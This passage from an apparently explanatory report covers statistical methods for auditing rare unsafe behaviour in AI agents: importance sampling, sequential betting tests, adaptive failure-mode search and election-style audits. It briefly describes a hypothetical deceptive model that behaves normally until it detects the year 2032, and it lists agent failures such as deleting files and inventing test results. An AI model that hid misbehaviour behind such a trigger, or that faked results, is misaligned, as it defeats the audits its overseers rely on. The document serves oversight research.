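Yang and colleagues warn that the usual diagnostics can't rule this out, since they use only the weights of sampled responses. The effective sample size would look acceptable here. Another common check is whether the weights of all responses, safe and unsafe, average about 1, but the expected average would be 0.99994 even without the missing kind of failure. If the auditors drew a tenth of the runs from the audited agent and calculated the weights for the mixture, no weight could exceed 10. That would prevent the most extreme overestimates, but the second kind of failure would still be absent from more than 99 percent of samples.

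Liu and colleagues observed this kind of error when they broadened the definition of toxic text after sampling. Two methods, including the one from Angell and colleagues, had searched for the most toxic stories. When Liu and colleagues reused those samples for the broader definition, both estimates were about 60 percent too low. The weighted ensemble, which draws all its text from the original model, had errors between 1 and 14 percent. An auditor who uses a proposal should therefore fix the definition of unsafe behavior first, then build a separate proposal for each known form of it.

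False positives from the judge do more damage here than in an ordinary sample when the behaviour is rare. In the example with 500 responses and a q of 0.0001, an unsafe response has a weight of 0.0005. Safe responses make up 80 percent of the proposal's output but nearly all of the audited model's, so their average weight is about 1.25. One safe response wrongly flagged by the judge therefore counts as much as 2,500 unsafe ones and raises the estimate from 0.01 to 0.26 percent. If the judge's false positive rate is 0.1 percent, a third of such audits would contain at least one such error.

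To extrapolate from a test set to a larger deployment, Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. A change in the traffic or an attacker who adapts can therefore invalidate the forecast. They tested their forecasts on deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test set, and a forecast for billions of prompts would have to extrapolate much further.

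The tail must also be regular, with no sudden jump beyond the sampled prompts. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its q could be practically zero for every prompt before then and close to 1 afterwards. The ten highest scores in a test would reflect only ordinary variation among harmless prompts, so the line through them would not predict the jump. For such cases, Hilton considers methods that examine the inside of a model more promising than those that observe only its behavior. So far, Hilton's group has tested its methods only on transformers of one to four layers.

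### What careful reading can catch

A few responses often account for most of an importance-sampling estimate, so having experts check a small number of responses can make the estimate much more accurate. In the example, the judge flags about 100 of the 500 responses, and the company's experts could read them all. If they have less time, they should start with the responses that have the largest weights. A safe response that the judge wrongly flagged will usually be among these, and removing it may change the estimate by a factor of 20 or more.

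A response with a large weight can also be truly unsafe. This suggests that the proposal underrepresents a form of the behavior that the audited model produces, and that the sample is missing other responses like it. The experts should then build a new proposal that covers them. By contrast, strange responses that only the altered copy would write have tiny weights, so the experts can leave them unread.

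As in any audit with a judge, auditors should use some of their readings to check a random sample of the unflagged responses. If the judge misses a tenth of the unsafe responses and their weights are typical, the estimate is only a tenth too low. A single missed response with a weight near 1 matters far more, because it would add about 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. Reading more responses cannot reveal a form of the behavior that the proposal never produced.

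When auditors forecast with the method of Jones and colleagues, the experts should read the flagged responses to the ten prompts with the highest scores, because the line is fitted to those prompts alone. They should also draw new responses to those prompts before fitting it. If 1,000 prompts all had a q of 1 percent and the auditors sampled 100 responses to each, a few prompts would show four or five failures by chance, and the line would predict a tail of higher failure rates that doesn't exist.

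## May auditors choose items and stop as they go?

The bounds so far assume that auditors fix the number of readings in advance, but auditors often look at the results as they come in before deciding whether to read more. Suppose the company plans 299 readings, with no failures allowed, to show that its agent's unsafe rate is below 1 percent. Each time it finds one failure too many, it extends the audit to the next plan, which allows one failure in 473 readings, then two in 628, then three in 773. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1 percent should pass at most 5 percent of the time, but with these four chances it passes 10.7 percent of the time.

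With unlimited chances, it would be certain to pass eventually. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh discuss this problem in *Always Valid Inference* (2015) for companies that compare two versions of a website and watch the results live. Even within 10,000 observations, the false positive rate can more than double.

Ordinary confidence intervals fail in the same way. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recalculated a nominal 95 percent interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true rate at every recalculation in only 53.5 percent of the audits.

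Early stopping also distorts the estimate. If auditors stop at the first unsafe run and report one divided by the number of runs they have read, their estimate will average 4.7 percent when the true rate is 1 percent.

Statisticians have criticized this habit since at least 1940, when Feller saw it in research on extrasensory perception. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56 percent admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. Ramdas and colleagues think that disapproval has achieved little and that researchers need methods that remain valid even if they check their results while collecting data.

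### Testing by betting

These methods treat a test as a bet. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the unsafe rate is at least 1 percent. Suppose the auditor bets that the rate is really 0.1 percent. Each item then multiplies the stake by its probability under the second rate divided by its probability under the first:

- a clean item multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009
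- an unsafe item multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1

If the true rate is exactly 1 percent, the stake after the next item is on average

0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

times what it was before, so the expected winnings are zero. At any higher rate they are negative. A running stake of this kind is an *e-process*: it never falls below zero, and if the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the auditor stops.

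The auditor rejects the hypothesis once the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted chance of error. For α = 5 percent, that is 20. If the hypothesis is true and the auditor stops on reaching 20, the average final stake is at least 20 times the chance of reaching 20. That average can't exceed 1, so the chance is at most 1/20. This result, called *Ville's inequality*, holds however often the auditor checks the stake.

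The stake reaches 20 after 332 clean items. Each failure divides it by ten, and it takes about 254 more clean items to recover. The table compares the total number of items read under this plan and the fixed plans.

| Unsafe items found | Fixed plan, chosen in advance | Bet on 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |
| 3 | 773 | 1,098 |

The fixed design of 299 items is an extreme case of the same bet. An auditor who bets on a rate of exactly zero multiplies the stake by 1/0.99 for each clean item and loses all of it at the first failure. The stake reaches 20 after 299 clean items. Betting on a rate of 0.1 percent takes 33 more items if none fail, but the audit can continue after a failure.

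This matters because good agents sometimes fail. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent passes the fixed test only 74 percent of the time. With the bet, it passes by item 332 in 72 percent of audits and by item 587 in 90 percent. It needs about 445 items on average. If the company's experts run out of time after 400 readings with one failure and a stake of 3.7, they can't yet support the claim, but they can resume from that stake next month, provided the agent hasn't changed.

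A poor bet doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it can increase the number of readings needed. With the bet on 0.1 percent, the stake tends to grow only if the true rate is below about 0.39 percent, so it will usually shrink for an agent with a rate of 0.5 percent, even though that agent is within the limit. The auditor can hedge by putting half the stake on 0.1 percent and half on 0.5 percent, in which case 387 clean items are enough.

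The auditor must fix each bet before seeing the item. If the hypothesis is true, each new item must also have at least a 1 percent chance of being unsafe, given everything seen so far. Random draws from the agent's runs meet this condition, but twenty prompts from one template may not, because after a few safe results the rest are likely to be safe too.

### When to give up

Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, published in 1945, uses the same running product and adds a lower threshold at which the auditor rejects the agent. Suppose the company accepts a 5 percent chance of passing an agent with a 1 percent unsafe rate and a 10 percent chance of rejecting one with a 0.1 percent rate. Wald's upper threshold is then (1 − 0.10)/0.05 = 18, and the lower is 0.10/(1 − 0.05) = 0.105. The auditor rejects the agent if, for example, a second failure turns up before about 260 clean items.

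*AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's sequential test to changes in an agent's success rate. It cites a classical theorem that no test with the same false-positive and false-negative rates needs fewer items on average when the true success rate is one of the two being compared. In one example, developers test whether an agent still succeeds 90 percent of the time or has dropped to 80 percent. A fixed-size test takes about 109 trials. By Wald's approximation, the sequential test takes about 54 on average, whether the true rate is 90 or 80 percent.

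### Stopping when an estimate looks precise

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) suggests another stopping rule for language model evaluations, which is to stop once estimated failure rates settle. It found that they did so after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt. This rule is risky for rare failures. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 percent has a 61 percent chance of producing no unsafe response in 50 attempts, and its estimated failure rate would then stay at zero throughout.

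*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a software package from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when a Bayesian interval is narrow enough. In nine tests with about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have skipped 57 to 97 percent of the trials. The scores differed from the full results by 0.6 percentage points on average. The threshold was an interval five points wide, which is narrow enough for comparing abilities but much too wide for a 1 percent safety limit.

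Pilditch relies on the principle that a Bayesian result depends only on the prior and the data, not on the reason for stopping. Ramdas and colleagues agree when the prior expresses what the analyst really believed beforehand, but warn that convenient default priors can cause problems. The principle also does not ensure that intervals will contain the true value at the stated rate over repeated audits. In one of Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94 percent intervals contained it about 80 percent of the time, and Pilditch states that the package guarantees an interval's width, not its coverage.

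When the estimated rate is below 1 percent, the package multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold, as an extra precaution for rare events. In a simple model with a uniform prior and no failures, this raises the number of items needed from 68 to 348.

### Searching for the worst group

Auditors also use early results to decide where to look next. If two database migrations go wrong, they will want to read more migrations. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) work out what auditors can conclude from such a search when nobody has written down how they choose items.

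The paper defines a *failure mode* as a group that makes up at least a share ε of the population and whose average score is below a threshold. It then tests two rival hypotheses. The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. The auditor's hypothesis is that the search will succeed, which means the auditor will have settled by item m on groups that are all below the threshold.

To test the model's hypothesis, the auditor names a suspect group before each item, draws a random item from it, and bets that the system is below the threshold in that group. If no failure mode exists, the expected winnings from every bet are at most zero, no matter why the auditor chose the group. The auditor can therefore conclude that a failure mode exists when the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5 percent chance of error.

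This can be very quick. Suppose the company's limit for every sizeable group is 1 percent, and an expert bets that 10 percent of migrations are unsafe. Each unsafe migration multiplies the stake by 10 and each clean one multiplies it by 0.91, so two unsafe migrations among the first 18 are enough.

Testing the auditor's hypothesis takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that even when the hypothesis is false, no valid test can reject it before item m with a probability above the test's permitted error rate, because the search might still improve. From item m onward, the auditor bets that the selected groups meet the threshold. If the stake reaches 20, the system passes the audit. For a limit of 1 percent and a bet on 0.1 percent, that again takes 332 clean items, on top of those used for the search. The two tests can be run together without correction, since the two hypotheses can't both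 be true.

A pass means that this search did not settle on a failure mode. It certifies the system only if the search is *consistent*, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the search eventually selects only groups below the threshold. Zhou and colleagues prove that, as m grows without limit, a system tested with a consistent search passes exactly when it has no failure mode. Random sampling combined with a model that learns where the system fails can meet this condition. But the proof assumes unlimited searching, and their main experiments used m = 40, so a pass after a search of that length is much weaker evidence.

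The first experiment simulated a system that answered 448 graduate-level science questions and did worse in chemistry. In the fastest cases, an auditor who knew where the weakness was could show after 15 to 25 answers that accuracy there was below the threshold of 85 percent. Reaching a conclusion from as few as 20 observations thus depended on knowing where to look and on the failure being large. Against a threshold of 85 percent, an auditor who bets that accuracy is 50 percent multiplies the stake by about 25 after four wrong answers and three right ones.

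Automated auditors that had to discover the weakness did worse than the informed auditor but much better than auditors following a fixed sampling plan. Auditors using fixed plans often passed systems that had a failure mode. Those verdicts were formally correct, since these searches would not find the problem, but Zhou and colleagues warn that readers could mistake a pass for evidence of robustness.

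Zhou and colleagues' second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human experts 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent across the 28 categories. The best automated auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often (the rank correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84). They have not yet tested the method with human auditors.

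### What adaptive choice cannot estimate

A search of this kind doesn't estimate the average unsafe rate. If the company's experts choose 400 transcripts by hunch and find 40 unsafe runs, the rate among all 10,000 could be anywhere from 0.4 to 96.4 percent. Estimating the average requires known inclusion probabilities, as in active testing, though these may depend on earlier results.

Stopping early is unsafe with an ordinary confidence interval, even when the selection probabilities are known. *CELEUS* (2026) tested an earlier method, Cer-Eval, which uses the results so far to regroup the remaining items and stops when its interval is narrow enough. In simulations, the final interval missed the true value 16.1 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. The CELEUS method, which corrects for the selection probabilities and builds its interval from an e-process, missed 2.1 percent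 of the time.

On three sets of ordinary classification and knowledge questions, it also needed 54 to 62 percent fewer labels than an e-process with random sampling. For film reviews, it reached an interval five points wide with 3,156 labels instead of 6,889. Without the weights, the estimated error rate was off by one to two percentage points throughout.

Ameur and colleagues propose a similar method for a stream of new agent runs, each labeled by a judge. It applies augmented inverse-probability weighting to one run at a time. With g, y and π as before (the prediction, the careful label and the chance of a reading), and R equal to 1 if an expert read the run and 0 otherwise, the auditor calculates for each candidate rate θ

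W = g − θ + (R/π) × (y − g)

If θ is the true rate, W is zero on average. The auditor splits the stake between a bet that W will tend to be positive and a bet that it will tend to be negative. After every run, the auditor multiplies the first bet's stake by 1 + λW and the second's by 1 − λW, where λ sets the size of the bet. The interval at any moment contains every θ for which the combined stake is still below 20.

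This interval contained the true rate at every look in 99.5 percent of the 200 simulated audits in which the ordinary interval so often failed, though it was wider on average. One reason for caution in the design is that λ must be smaller than the lowest reading probability. If some runs have only a 2 percent chance of being read, a single surprising label can count as 50, and the auditor has to keep every bet small enough to survive it.

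The guarantee applies to one unchanged agent on independently drawn tasks. It does not cover clustered tasks, an agent that its developers update during the audit, or draws without replacement from a small benchmark. For the company's 10,000 transcripts, the CELEUS method fits better because it was built for sampling without replacement from a fixed pool.

### A model from elections

Election officials already use sequential audits in which observers can check every step. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, explain how to confirm a reported winner by examining a random sample of paper ballots. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong.

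Suppose a candidate reportedly won 60 percent of the valid votes. The auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1.18 for each sampled ballot that shows a vote for the winner and by 0.82 for each vote for anyone else. These multipliers compare how likely each vote would be if the winner's share were 59 percent with how likely it would be in a tie. With a risk limit of 10 percent, the auditors stop and confirm the result once the score exceeds 9.9. If the score falls below 0.011, they count every ballot by hand.

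Fourteen straight votes for the winner would be enough to stop the audit. The expected number of ballots is 120 if the winner actually received 60 percent of the vote, and 3,860 if the winner received 52 percent. This number hardly depends on how many people voted. Auditing California's 2008 presidential result, with 13.7 million ballots and 61.1 percent for Barack Obama, would have taken about 97 ballots.

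A *comparison audit* checks a machine's reading of each sampled ballot against a human's, much as experts check a judge's labels. In 2011, auditors in Merced County, California, confirmed a mayoral election with a margin of under 200 votes by examining 198 of 7,120 ballots, and all the readings matched. The machine's readings had been on a public website since before the audit, so nobody could alter them afterwards. Four people each supplied two digits of the number that determined the random draw.

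Most of this procedure carries over to AI audits. The company can publish a numbered list of its runs and the judge's labels, or a cryptographic fingerprint of them if they are confidential, before several parties generate the random draw. It can also set the rules for borderline transcripts beforehand, as election officials do for unclear ballots.

An election audit can always fall back on a full hand count because the true record exists on paper. The company could similarly read the transcripts of all 10,000 finished runs, but at ten minutes each this would take about 1,700 hours. It would also produce only the experts' labels, and a transcript can be harder to interpret than a ballot. Next month's runs haven't happened yet, so there is nothing to read. The company therefore needs another default for when the evidence is insufficient, such as keeping the agent's permissions restricted until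 the stake reaches 20.

### Testing many behaviors

The company may want to show that each of 20 behaviors, from deleting files to inventing test results, occurs in less than 1 percent of runs. Suppose each occurs in exactly 1 percent, independently of the others. If auditors read 299 runs and test each behavior separately at the 5 percent level, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one behavior will wrongly appear to be below the limit.

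The *Bonferroni correction* divides the allowance for error by the number of tests. Each behavior gets 0.05/20, or 0.25 percent, and the number of clean items rises to

ln(0.0025)/ln(0.99) ≈ 596.1

which rounds up to 597, about twice the 299 for one behavior. The experts can check the same transcripts for all 20 behaviors, and the cost grows slowly: 200 behaviors would take 826. With the bet on 0.1 percent, the threshold for each of 20 behaviors rises from 20 to 400, which takes 663 clean items.

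The company needs the correction if it will report a separate verdict for each behavior and wants all of them to be right. It can skip the correction if it will make only a single claim, that all 20 rates are below 1 percent, and only when every test has passed. If even one behavior is over the limit, the company would make that claim only if that behavior's own test wrongly passed, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. Some election audits work this way. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) describes one that keeps a separate score for each condition the result depends on and approves the result only after every score has passed 1/α.

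A company that screens many minor behaviors might accept a few wrong verdicts. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) covers a procedure that limits the expected share of wrong verdicts among those announced. With 20 behaviors and a 5 percent limit, the company may announce k behaviors as safe if each has a stake of at least 400/k. Announcing all 20 requires a stake of at least 20 for each, while announcing only one requires a stake of at least 400. The procedure is a poor choice for severe harms, because a wrong verdict might concern the worst of them.

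### What to write down first

*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) defends many uses of repeated testing, but discusses the concern that nobody can calculate the overall error rate unless researchers specify the number of looks in advance. An e-process removes that problem, but the company should still register the limit, the behaviors, the labeling rules, α and the method of choosing bets before anyone reads a transcript. Otherwise it could choose its bets after seeing which ones would have won.

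It should also register what happens after a failed audit. Suppose the company changes the agent, restarts with a new stake of 1, and repeats this until some version passes. Each test is valid for its own version, but if ten versions in a row all have an unsafe rate of 1 percent, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40 percent.

To keep the total at 5 percent, the company can allow 2.5 percent for the first version, 1.25 percent for the second, and half the previous allowance for each later one. The first version then needs a stake of 40, which takes 408 clean items, and each later version needs about 77 more clean items than the one before.
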